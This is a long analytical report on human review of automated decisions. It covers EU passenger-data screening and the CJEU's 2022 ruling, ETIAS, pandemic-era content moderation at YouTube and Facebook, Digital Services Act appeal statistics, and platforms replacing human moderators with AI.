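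| Per 100,000 passengers | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched by the software | 250 | 590 |
| Passed on after review | 40 | 110 |
| Dropped | 210 | 480 |
| Share of matches dropped | 84% | 81% |

At the 2019 rates, planes carrying 200 passengers would average slightly more than one match per flight and one referral every four or five flights. The Commission concludes that the system is well targeted and spares nearly all honest travellers. Officers do leave nearly everyone alone, but the low referral rate isn't evidence that they stop the right people.

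The reviewers dropped about four matches in five, so on average they were not rubber-stamping. Spanish officers, by comparison, reportedly kept 95% of VioGén scores. Many of the matches were probably false, as expected when so few air passengers are serious criminals.

However, either excellent or useless reviewers could have produced the Commission's percentages. Suppose that 100 of the 590 matches were genuine. A very good reviewer might pass on all 100, along with 10 false ones. A reviewer who picked 110 matches at random would pass on about 19 genuine ones and drop the other 81. The percentages would be identical because both reviewers would pass on 110 matches.

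A dropped match may also have been correct. Reviewers drop some matches because they can't confirm the passenger's identity, and one member state said a large majority of its matches were dropped for this reason. Reviewers are also supposed to drop a correct match if the person is wanted for an offence outside the Directive, which covers only terrorism and a list of serious crimes. Member states told the Commission that this raises ethical concerns, since police officers normally have a duty to act when they come across an offence.

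Some countries compare bookings with every type of alert in the Schengen system and leave staff to remove the irrelevant matches, while others search only selected alerts or don't use that system at all. The share of matches that a country drops therefore depends on how it sets up the search as well as on how often the software is wrong. The Commission acknowledges that the national statistics are not standardised, which also makes the jump in matches between 2018 and 2019 hard to interpret.

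The figures don't include missed suspects, whether the software failed to match them or a reviewer dropped them. Reviewers often don't find out what happened to the people they referred, because the police give them little feedback. Some authorities cite confidentiality or the length of investigations as reasons. In one country, the authorities believed they had no legal basis for reporting back on individual cases.

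Units could estimate the misses by looking up the past flights of people later convicted of smuggling, while the records still exist. They could then count how many of these people the software had matched and how many of those matches the reviewers had dropped. The European Commission is evaluating the Directive again, according to its *Passenger name record (PNR)*, and it could ask units for these counts.

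### *Ligue des droits humains*

The Belgian human rights group Ligue des droits humains challenged the system, and Belgium's Constitutional Court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In June 2022 the CJEU upheld the Directive but interpreted it narrowly. For example, the CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022) explains that a country can extend the system to all flights within the EU only if it faces a genuine terrorist threat, present or foreseeable.

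The court first considered how far the system intrudes on privacy. The system examines everyone who flies, whether or not they are under suspicion, and the judges called this surveillance "continuous, untargeted and systematic". Fighting terrorism and serious crime can justify such an intrusion, but only as far as it is strictly necessary.

The judges said that in 2018 and 2019 human review had found at least five out of six matches (83%) to be incorrect. The 2019 figure was actually 81%. More importantly, the court counted every dropped match as incorrect, although some were only unconfirmed or outside the Directive's scope. Its broader point still holds, because most matches gave the authorities no usable reason to act.

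The CJEU nevertheless accepted the system because the system had already identified some dangerous passengers. But it held that the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human check. In *Bridges*, English judges had refused to accept an officer's check in place of an investigation into bias. The CJEU relied more heavily on human review, so it set conditions for how people carry it out.

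Member states must give reviewers clear and precise rules, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law. The court wanted each unit to follow a uniform practice and use objective criteria to decide whether a passenger might really be involved in crime. Without shared criteria, different reviewers could treat two passengers with the same booking differently, and a supervisor would struggle to say which reviewer was wrong.

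According to another Verfassungsblog (2023) article, the software's preset criteria must also take account of circumstances that point to innocence, and units must update the criteria to reduce false matches. For the funeral traveller, a return ticket booked together with relatives might count in their favour.

The judges also said that passengers must be able to decide, with full knowledge of the relevant facts, whether to go to court. Verfassungsblog takes this to mean that units must notify people after a verified match, which neither the Directive nor most national laws expressly required in 2023. Without notice, a passenger may assume that a search was random. Early notice could warn a smuggler, but the authorities could wait until the investigation is over. The European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the PNR Directive in light of the CJEU judgment* (2025) was still addressing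 how to apply the court's conditions almost three years after the judgment.

The campaign network EDRi, in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022), criticises the court for accepting error-prone suspicion because a manual review follows. The criticism has some force, because a reviewer can prevent a wrongful search only by first reading about the private travel of someone who has usually done nothing wrong. That is still a much smaller harm than a search or an arrest.

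The court also did not say how many false matches would be too many. A single limit would be hard to justify, because an error rate of five in six might be tolerable if a match only leads an official to read a booking, but unacceptable if officers arrested everyone the software matched. The court could have set a limit for the matches that remain after review, but it would have needed figures that nobody had collected.

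### Criteria that change through machine learning

The Directive requires the criteria to be "pre-determined". The court held that this rules out machine learning systems that can change the assessment process, including the criteria and their weights, "without human intervention or review". IEU Monitoring (2024) reprints this part of the court's press release.

The judges' main concern was that such systems are opaque. If reviewers can't find out why the program matched a passenger, they can check only the result, and their review becomes pointless. It is also hard for the passenger to prove in court that a match was discriminatory without knowing what caused it.

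If a unit's staff give points for a cash payment, a late booking and a particular travel agency, a reviewer can see which of these applied and look for an innocent explanation. But if a program adjusts the points every night based on recent arrests, it may have replaced the ones that led to a match by the time the passenger complains. A record of each version would help, but only if people could understand what the program had learned.

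Another Verfassungsblog (2023) article calls the ruling ambiguous and suggests that machine learning might be acceptable under very strict conditions. Developers could train a model once, have staff approve it and then prevent further changes. The court's wording appears to allow this, but its reasoning may not, because a complex model can be just as opaque after it stops changing. A simple model whose reasons staff can read would be easier to defend.

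Fixed criteria can discriminate too. The Directive bans criteria based on race, religion and other sensitive characteristics, though in 2020 the Commission found that four countries had not correctly adopted this ban. Criteria based on a route or travel agency can also discriminate, because either can be closely linked to ethnicity. Reviewers are no more likely to notice this from single matches than the officers in South Wales were. But the units keep data on passengers who didn't match, so they could at least compare match rates between routes.

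### ETIAS

The EU plans to combine automated checks and human review in a new travel permit. Visitors who don't need a visa, such as Americans and Britons, will have to apply online through the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) before travelling to 30 European countries. Under the regulation that created ETIAS in 2018, software will compare each application with security and migration databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. If it finds no matches, the system will grant the permit automatically.

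If the software finds a match, staff at a central unit run by Frontex, the EU's border agency, will check whether it concerns the applicant. If it does, or they are unsure, they will send the case to a national unit, whose staff will decide. The unit must assess each case individually and may not refuse anyone automatically because of a match with the risk indicators. Most applicants should get an answer within minutes, but a decision can take up to four days, or 14 if staff request more documents and 30 if they hold an interview, according to *Travelers Get a Reprieve as Europe Pushes Back Its ETIAS Entry Requirement* (Price, 2026).

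A person will therefore examine an application before any refusal but not before most approvals. This protects applicants from false matches, but it won't catch dangerous people whom the software misses. Border guards will still check permit holders on arrival and can turn them away.

As of early December 2026, ETIAS is not operating and accepts no applications. The EU planned to launch it in November 2023 but has postponed it several times. *EU again pushes back ETIAS travel authorization scheme, with launch date uncertain* (Donmez, 2026) links the latest delay partly to technical problems and long queues at the Entry/Exit System, which records visitors' border crossings and biometric data. Before the European Council's October meeting, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a launch in 2027, according to Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju!* There is no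 exact date, although Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe* cites a Polish newspaper's report that the Polish government expects the launch between April and June.

Applicants who are refused a permit will have the right to appeal in the country that made the decision, under that country's law. The refusal must give the grounds and explain how to appeal. These applicants are better off than many PNR passengers, who may never learn that software picked them out. But an applicant in Toronto may need a lawyer in Warsaw to contest the decision, and might not win until after the planned trip.

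## What happened when platforms sent their moderators home in 2020

European officials must review every passenger match before anyone acts on it. Large social media platforms handle too many posts for that, so their software removes some posts automatically and sends only some of the rest to human moderators. In March 2020 the pandemic closed the offices where many of these moderators worked. YouTube and Facebook then relied more on software, and their figures for the following months give some idea of what the moderators had contributed.

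### How a post comes down

Content moderation means deciding which posts and accounts a platform should remove, limit or keep. It often starts with a classifier, a program that has learned from earlier human decisions to predict whether a post breaks a particular rule. A separate system then uses the prediction to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a reviewer, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). Meta, which was called Facebook until 2021, owns Facebook and Instagram.

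King and Gotimer (2020), in *How We Review Content*, explain that Facebook's systems may remove a post when they rate it almost certain to break the rules, and otherwise queue it for people to review. The software ranks the queue by how harmful a post could be, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. A mild insult that few people have seen may therefore never reach a reviewer, even if someone reports it.

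People can usually appeal a removal. On YouTube, a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision handles the appeal, according to Google's *Transparency Report*.

Reviewers matter most for posts that look suspicious but don't clearly break the rules. If 400 of 1,000 such posts break the rules, reviewers who are right 90% of the time would leave up 40 bad posts and remove 60 good ones. Without reviewers, the platform can leave all 1,000 up, including the 400 bad ones, or remove them all, including the 600 good ones. A better classifier would make this group smaller, but changing the removal threshold only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other.

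### Why context defeats simple rules

Software is very good at finding copies of a picture that reviewers have already rejected. It has more trouble telling whether a small change alters the meaning. Meta gives the example of an image with a false headline about public health. A screenshot of the image with a menu bar at the top is still false, but a third version, with two words changed, is true. A program that matches images too strictly will miss the screenshot, while one that matches too loosely will remove the true version.

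Satire often repeats the words it mocks, and a news report may contain the same footage as a propaganda video. In a 2019 paper, Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues listed satirical commentary and Kurdish activism among the speech that platforms' extremism rules had affected. The Star's *‘Lost memories’* (2020) describes how Baraa Razzouk, a student journalist who filmed bombings, protests and the opening of a health centre in Syria, lost videos to automated moderation. Medical images cause a similar problem, because a nudity ban may have an exception for health education that depends on why someone posted the picture.

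A person can read the caption, look at the rest of the account or ask a colleague who speaks the language, but may still be unsure. Claire Wardle of First Draft, a group that worked on misinformation, said in 2020 that machines were nowhere near understanding a "dog whistle", but added that even humans struggle.

### YouTube casts a wider net

YouTube's software normally flags videos for human reviewers, who clear millions of them every quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). When the company lost much of its review capacity, it let the software remove more videos without human review rather than limit removals to what the remaining staff could check. It knew that some of the removed videos would be harmless. For violent extremism and child safety, it accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

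The totals below come from YouTube's enforcement reports, as relayed in Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
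| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

In September 2020 YouTube brought back more human moderators. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the machines were good at finding potentially harmful videos but often not as good at deciding which to remove. He also defended their speed, pointing out that more than half of the removed videos had no views and more than 80% had fewer than ten. Low (2020) reprints the interview in *Why YouTube Had To Replace AI With Humans For Pandemic Content Moderation*.

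### How many removals were wrong?

Half of the appeals succeeded, but the share of all removals that were mistakes was probably lower, because people who know they broke a rule have less reason to appeal. The number of mistakes was still probably well above 161,000, since about 97% of removals never led to an appeal. YouTube made about 800,000 mistakes that quarter if one in five owners of wrongly removed videos appealed, and more than three million if only one in twenty did.

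The higher figure is plausible. Reviewers had been clearing millions of flagged videos a quarter, and removals rose by 5.3 million when many of those reviewers stopped work. Someone whose video had no viewers may not have bothered to appeal.

YouTube also mostly stopped issuing strikes, the penalties that can eventually lead to the loss of a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed. This protected users from some of the software's mistakes but gave them less to gain from an appeal. Unsuccessful appeals fell from about 2% of removals to 1.4%, which is consistent with a weaker incentive to appeal. If the owners of wrongly removed videos also became less likely to appeal, the fourfold increase in reinstatements understates the rise in mistakes.

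In *COVID-19 is triggering a massive experiment in algorithmic content moderation*, Faddoul (2020) recognised early how much could be learned from the change. It was a natural experiment, in which an outside event alters conditions that researchers could not easily alter themselves. But it was not a clean one, because YouTube decided to remove more doubtful videos at the same time as it lost reviewers. Had it chosen to leave more of those videos up, removals might have fallen and the share of successful appeals might have barely changed. The figures therefore measure the effect of replacing reviewers with a deliberately aggressive filter.

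Uploads probably changed as well, since people were stuck at home and there was a new disease to spread rumours about. The first quarter is also an imperfect baseline, because the software took on more work in March and users have 30 days to appeal. Still, its 25% success rate for appeals was close to the 22% that Tubefilter reported for the last quarter of 2019, although YouTube later revised how it counts appeals. Wrongful removals almost certainly rose, since YouTube admits it accepted lower accuracy, but it is much harder to say by how much.

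The Syrian Archive, which preserves evidence of human rights abuses, runs a program every month to see which of the posts it has saved are still online. Sight Magazine reports that the share of its YouTube material that had disappeared rose from 13% to 20% in the first part of 2020. The group called this a rough doubling, though it is an increase of about half. This check can pick up wrongful removals that nobody appealed, but it may also count videos that their owners deleted.

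### Facebook removes more hate speech and less self-harm

Facebook's figures both rose and fell. The table shows how many Instagram posts the company acted on. The figures for the first two quarters come from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) and Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (2020), and those for the third quarter come from Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020).

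| Instagram, 2020 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation | 1.0 million | 479,000 | 1.0 million |
| Hate speech | 809,000 | 3.3 million | 6.5 million |

Facebook attributed the rise in hate speech removals mainly to better detection software, which it had extended to more languages. In the company's *Press Call Transcript* (2020), Guy Rosen, its vice president for integrity, said other removals fell because reviewers could not look at such graphic material at home with other people around them. The company therefore began bringing a small number of reviewers back to the office.

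The falls therefore partly reflect working conditions and don't prove that software could never judge these posts. They also reflect the software's reliance on human decisions. Once a reviewer rejects an image, the software can find and remove identical or nearly identical copies, so if no one reviews the image, many copies may stay online.

Instagram's figures support this explanation fairly well because they fell sharply and then recovered. Facebook's are less clear. The number of suicide and self-injury posts it acted on fell from 1.7 million to 911,000, but it had already dropped from 5 million in the quarter before, mostly before the offices closed. Any of these drops could reflect weaker enforcement, a change in what people posted, or both.

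Appeals almost disappeared. On Facebook, appeals over adult nudity fell from 2.3 million in the first quarter to 12,600 in the second, according to the company's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020). Instagram recorded none in any category. Users could still tell the company they disagreed, but staff looked at these responses in aggregate and didn't promise to review each post again.

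The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that Instagram restored 16,200 posts after appeals over child nudity and exploitation in the first quarter of 2020, but only 10 in the second. If the error rate had stayed the same, nearly 8,000 posts should have been restored in the second quarter.

EFF also notes that Instagram restored only 70 posts that it had removed as terrorist content, while Facebook restored 533,000, and attributes the difference to Facebook's appeals. But Facebook restored those posts without an appeal, and it doesn't appear to have processed any appeals in that category. Its staff or software must have found the mistakes some other way, perhaps by spotting one bad rule that had removed thousands of posts. Checking a whole batch can sometimes correct far more errors than individual complaints, though it may miss an unusual post.

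Some of the changes outlasted the emergency. King and Gotimer announced in August 2020 that Facebook would use automation first for more kinds of violation, leaving reviewers more time for appeals. Three years later the company was still telling some users it had too many reports to review theirs, according to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023).

### A breast cancer post in Brazil

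In October 2020, during a women's health campaign in Brazil called Pink October, a user posted a pink image on Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered female nipples. A classifier trained to find nudity removed the post, although Facebook's rules expressly allowed such pictures for breast cancer awareness.

The user appealed to Facebook without success, then to the Oversight Board, which Facebook had set up to make binding rulings on some of its content decisions. Facebook discovered the mistake and restored the post only after the Board selected the case on 1 December, when the campaign month had already ended. The Board did not establish whether a person had looked at the first appeal.

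Facebook asked the Board to drop the case because both sides now agreed. The Board refused, saying in its decision *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* that the user was entitled to a full explanation and that the ruling could affect similar posts. If the Board had dropped such cases, Facebook could have avoided any ruling by correcting each mistake as soon as the Board noticed it.

On 28 January 2021 the Board overturned the removal. It applied the Covenant's test for restrictions on expression, which companies can follow voluntarily. The rules were unclear because Instagram's guidelines did not mention the exception that appeared in Facebook's. The Board accepted that protecting children and victims of leaked intimate images was a legitimate aim, but found that automatically removing useful health information without adequate safeguards was disproportionate. Because the nudity rule treats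 women's nipples differently from men's, mistakes in enforcing it also mostly affect women.

The Board accepted that software may need to act at once against child abuse images, before any human review, provided that users can appeal to a person and staff regularly audit a representative sample of removals. Facebook had argued that the Board should judge only the outcome, not the method. That is reasonable for deciding whether this post should stay up, but the method affects whether the company finds later mistakes. If software makes the first decision and nobody reads the appeal, the company may never learn that the decision was wrong.

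### What Meta changed

The Board thought the software had failed to recognise the words "breast cancer" in Portuguese. Meta disputed this in its response, saying that some users add those words to pornography to evade detection, and that the software had been trained on too few genuine health posts to tell the difference.

Meta also said that it usually automates removals only when the software is at least as accurate as its reviewers. An overall accuracy rate can hide this kind of error. If 100 of 10,000 nude images are legitimate health posts, software that removes all 10,000 is right 99% of the time but wrong about every health post. Reviewers who misjudge 2% of each group are less accurate overall, but they would keep 98 of the 100 health posts online.

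Meta added breast cancer awareness to Instagram's guidelines and improved its detection of text in images in July 2021. In one 30-day period in 2023, the improvement helped send human reviewers 2,500 more posts that the software would previously have removed, according to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*. That is a gain, though it would be useful to know how many of those posts the reviewers kept up.

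Meta declined to guarantee that a person would review appeals over automated nudity removals. The Board noted in its later decision *Breast Self-Exam* that Meta said it already audited such removals but had published nothing to show this. In that case, Meta had removed an animated video about checking for lumps nine years after a user in Spain posted it. Meta again restored the post only after the Board pointed out the removal.

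### Accuracy figures in 2025 and 2026

Meta now publishes an estimate of its precision, the share of removals that were correct. People label a sample of removed posts, so the estimate includes mistakes that nobody appealed, unlike YouTube's figures from 2020. Precision was above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives figures of about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram by the end of June 2026.

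About one removal in ten was therefore a mistake in late 2025. Meta also points out that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. As with face scans in Western Australia, the second percentage is smaller mostly because the system left so many people alone. Users posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, and 0.1% of even 100 billion is 100 million.

Precision covers removals by both people and software, so it doesn't show which makes more mistakes. It also leaves out harmful posts that stay up. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would require "much higher confidence" before its filters removed anything (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). Meta later reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75%. Social Media Today argues that less enforcement inevitably means fewer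 mistakes. Precision can also improve because decisions become more accurate, and Meta is moving more of the work to newer AI models, but a fair comparison would also need the number of missed violations.

According to the quarterly figures that Google displayed in March 2025, YouTube removed 9.5 million videos, received 482,000 appeals and reinstated 72,000 videos. Appeals succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 25% in early 2020. But owners appealed removals nearly twice as often as they had then, so YouTube reinstated a slightly larger share of all removed videos, about 0.8% compared with 0.7%.

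## Complaints against removed posts and closed accounts in Europe

When Facebook closed its offices in 2020, it almost stopped handling appeals. A large platform could not lawfully do that in the EU today. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, gives users a right to challenge decisions about their posts and accounts, and platforms may not use software alone to decide these complaints. Platforms have reversed millions of decisions as a result, but the right has worked badly for people who lose their whole account.

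### From a removed post to a court

The platform must first tell the user what it did and why, in a "statement of reasons". This duty covers removed posts, closed accounts and posts that the platform shows to fewer people. The statement must identify the rule, the facts behind the decision and any part software played. In the first half of 2025, 99% of decisions enforced platforms' own terms and conditions, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

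The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Article 20(6), as published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on these complaints and bars platforms from making those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". Read strictly, this means a person has to consider every complaint, but a platform might argue that software can draft the answers while staff oversee the system and check some of them. The EU's rule for airline passengers leaves less room for that argument because it requires officials to review each match "by non-automated means".

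If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets the user go to a certified dispute body outside the platform. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but need not follow its decision. The user may also sue at any stage, and a court can bind the platform, but few people would hire a lawyer to recover a deleted video.

### Automated decisions and complaints in numbers

Platforms send their statements of reasons to a public database. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous six months, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated. That percentage is a poor guide to social media because a few marketplaces dominate the data. Maynard's *DSA Transparency Database* reports that Google Shopping alone delists hundreds of millions of products a month.

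TikTok relies on software far more than the average suggests. It removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*).

In the Act's first two years, users challenged 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. The rate was higher in the second half of 2025, according to the largest platforms' reports, which Maynard combined in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*.

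| Service, July–December 2025 | Complaints decided | Reversed, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 15.3 million | 36% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 10% |
| All services that reported outcomes | 45.3 million | 39% |

The total leaves out 17.8 million complaints to Google Search, which reported no outcomes. It includes marketplaces such as SHEIN, which reversed 93.5% of the decisions that sellers and others contested. Some of those sellers may have supplied a missing document or corrected a listing, so the original decisions were not necessarily wrong.

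### Why 39% is not the error rate

As with YouTube's appeals in 2020, the share of complaints that succeed depends on both who complains and how often the platform is wrong. Suppose two platforms each remove a million posts, and their reviewers judge every complaint correctly.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Complaints about wrongful removals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
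| Complaints about correct removals | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Reversal rate | 40% | 40% |
| Error rate | 2% | 10% |

Platform B makes five times as many mistakes as Platform A, but their reversal rates are identical because only a tenth of Platform B's wronged users complain, compared with half of Platform A's. Platform B's users may not know about the complaint system or may have given up on it.

A low reversal rate is just as hard to interpret. YouTube's 10% rate could mean that its removals are accurate, that many users file hopeless complaints, or that its reviewers are too ready to uphold the first decision. In the same six months, YouTube issued 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints". If it judged those complaints fairly, hopeless complaints probably explain part of the low rate.

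TikTok's figures are hard to reconcile. For the second half of 2025 it reported that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions were "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today. But it reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints in that period. If all of those had been mistakes by the software, a 2.4% error rate would imply nearly 300 million automated decisions. Many of the complaints may have concerned other things, such as restricted comments or decisions by human moderators. A breakdown of reversals by type of decision would show how many involved automated enforcement.

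### Outside dispute bodies and missing evidence

Very few people take a failed complaint to an outside dispute body. The largest platforms reported 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, roughly one for every 3,000 complaints they had decided. The dispute bodies ruled on 7,770, and 85.5% of those rulings went against the platform.

Many of the rulings against platforms probably involved no review of the post, so they don't necessarily show that the platforms' own reviews were wrong. A dispute body can rule for the user by default when a platform doesn't send the disputed material within 30 days. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives figures for one such body, which covers six social media platforms and is free for users.

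| Outcome, April 2025–March 2026 | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |
| Platform overturned after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| Platform upheld after review | 1,193 | 12% |

Counting defaults, users won 88% of these cases, but they won only 59% of those in which somebody examined the material. The 59% figure includes many disputes about posts that a platform had left up, and campaign groups brought a large share of those disputes. For removed posts, the Centre disagreed with the platform in 52% of nearly 600 reviewed cases.

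Platforms may not act on a decision in the user's favour. Appeals Centre Europe often doesn't learn whether a platform followed its decision. Of more than 1,000 decisions in disputes from three campaign groups, it knows of only a handful that platforms acted on. The process can still help individuals. A Czech photographer challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in December 2025. The Centre found that the nipples were blurred in line with Meta's rules, and Meta restored the photograph in March 2026. Cases take 65 days on average, which is tolerable for a work of art but too slow for a post about an election a week away.

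The system works worst for closed accounts. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them but could review fewer than 150, and it overturned the platform's decision in 35% of those. Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 cases. Some platforms said they couldn't locate the post or sent only the short biography from the user's profile. If a platform really can't find the post that led it to close an account, it is hard to see how its staff could have reviewed the user's complaint properly.

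The 35% may also be unrepresentative, because platforms might find it easier to produce evidence in strong cases. The Centre doesn't accept disputes about child sexual abuse material, which excludes many of the people who most needed an independent reviewer in 2025.

### Accused of child exploitation

For months in 2025, tens of thousands of people around the world complained that Meta had wrongly closed their Instagram or Facebook accounts. Many said the company had accused them of child sexual exploitation. More than 500 contacted the BBC. None of the users described in its investigation, *Angry, confused and worried about police*, learned which post had broken the rules.

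Yassmine Boussihmed, who runs a dress shop in Eindhoven, spent five years building an account with more than 5,000 followers. Meta closed it, citing "account integrity", and she lost clients. Meta restored the account after journalists asked about her case, then suspended her personal account five minutes later.

In May, Meta closed the account of a former teacher in London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, over alleged child exploitation. He spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and confirmed the violation. Meta apologised and restored the account at the end of July, then banned him again within hours of a press enquiry. The human review apparently repeated the original mistake, but what the moderator saw is unknown. The moderator may have approved the earlier decision without properly checking it, or may have had misleading evidence.

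He also lived outside the EU, where the DSA gave him no rights. The DSA did give Boussihmed rights, and it required Meta to tell her the facts behind its decision, but a journalist got her a result before the complaint system did.

Many users believed that AI had closed their accounts and then rejected their appeals. They said the only way to reach a person was to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription service, and that even this often failed. According to Hannes Snellman's *Due diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, Article 12 requires platforms in the EU to offer a means of contact that does "not solely rely on automated tools". Users shouldn't have to buy a subscription for such contact.

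Meta did not comment on these claims. In June 2025 it acknowledged that it had wrongly banned some Facebook groups but denied a wider problem with accounts. In July it announced that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children. Most of those closures may well have protected children, but if only 1% were mistakes, Meta wrongly accused more than 6,000 people of sexualising children.

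Users also feared that the police would come to their door. That fear was understandable, because Meta's platforms sent more than 2.6 million reports of child exploitation to an American clearing house in the last quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

### Regulators and the Oversight Board respond

In October 2025 the European Commission made a preliminary finding that the ways Meta lets users challenge its moderation decisions did not comply with the Digital Services Act (DSA). Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports that the finding also covered Meta's system for reporting illegal content. A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company can answer before the Commission decides.

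The Oversight Board published its first decision on a closed account in June 2026. Meta had chosen the case, which was easy to decide because the account's owner had posted pictures of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed that permanent closure was right. More than 750 people sent comments that met the Board's terms, and many described false accusations of child exploitation or appeals that failed within moments.

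The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) calls these reports anecdotal but sensibly concludes from them that an appeal is not effective if the platform runs the same information through the same automated process again. Users should be able to explain in writing why the decision was wrong, and people should review borderline cases first, especially where a single violation can close an account.

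The Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot. It still can't take complaints about closed accounts directly from users. Its decision also shows that someone threatened by a user may have as much trouble reaching a reviewer as a user whose account is closed. Meta acted on the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew.

### Replacing moderators with AI

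Meta and TikTok are cutting the number of people who could do such reviews. Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would rely less on outside contractors and give more moderation to advanced AI systems, once these consistently performed better than its current methods. Its moderators for the EU fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 within months, according to Social Media Today. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, 41% fewer than in October 2024.

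TikTok announced further cuts in July 2026. The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff* (2026) reports that the company put 667 jobs in Dublin at risk and planned 321 new ones. Most of the affected jobs were in trust and safety, which handles moderation, according to Eurofound. TikTok said it was moving resources from "legacy frontline tasks" to more specialised work that requires judgement, Net Influencer reports.

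The companies have a reasonable case for using AI to moderate posts. It can act on a post in seconds and at any hour. In Meta's early tests, its new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. AI also spares people some harmful work. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) describes moderators who had to watch beheadings and child abuse, and 140 former moderators at one consultancy were diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder.

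Consistency is a more doubtful advantage of automated moderation. Software can treat identical posts alike where two reviewers may disagree, but it can also repeat one mistake thousands of times. Meta says a bug more than doubled its wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025.

The unions mainly object that users will be less safe. In October 2025 they and online safety campaigners asked British MPs to investigate more than 400 planned job cuts in London, according to the TUC's *Unions and online safety campaigners call on MPs*. An Irish union gave a similar warning about job cuts in Dublin in the Irish Examiner's *Loss of up to 300 Irish jobs at TikTok*. The unions want to protect their members' jobs and the companies want to cut costs, so the evidence on languages and appeals matters more than their assurances.

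Meta says its new systems cover the languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages before, but a system that covers a language may still misread its slurs and jokes. The Slovak group digiQ challenged posts that platforms had left up, mostly hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that the platforms had never assessed. Appeals Centre Europe sided with the group in 84% of the cases it reviewed. The group chose which posts to dispute, so this isn't an error rate for Slovak. It also doesn't show that people would do better, since platforms employed human moderators at the time too. Better AI might help small languages most, because companies have seldom hired many reviewers for them, but someone who speaks the language would still have to test whether it does.

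The objection about appeals seems stronger to the extent that similar software handles both the original decision and the appeal. Suppose software wrongly closes 1,000 accounts and every owner appeals. A second run of the same program would restore almost none. A human reviewer who recognised three quarters of the mistakes would restore 750, and a different AI system that read the users' explanations might restore many too. Meta promises that people will keep "a key role" in appeals over closed accounts, which could mean anything from reading each appeal to approving the software's policy.

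### What it would cost to review everything

The usual objection to more human review is that platforms make too many decisions. The table gives a rough cost, assuming one minute per decision, 900 working hours per reviewer in six months and €30 an hour.

| What people would review | Decisions in six months | Full-time reviewers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every EU complaint to TikTok | 15.4 million | About 290 | €8 million |
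| Every automated TikTok removal in the EU | 98 million | About 1,800 | €49 million |
| Every fully automated decision in the EU database | 1.6 billion | About 30,000 | €820 million |

A reviewer can judge an obvious spam post in one minute, but not a long video or a political joke in dialect. If each review took five minutes, TikTok would need about 9,000 extra reviewers to check its automated removals, more than twice its present EU moderation staff. If each took one minute, it would need fewer people than it has cut since October 2024. Human review of every removal would therefore be expensive for TikTok, but possible if the reviews were quick.

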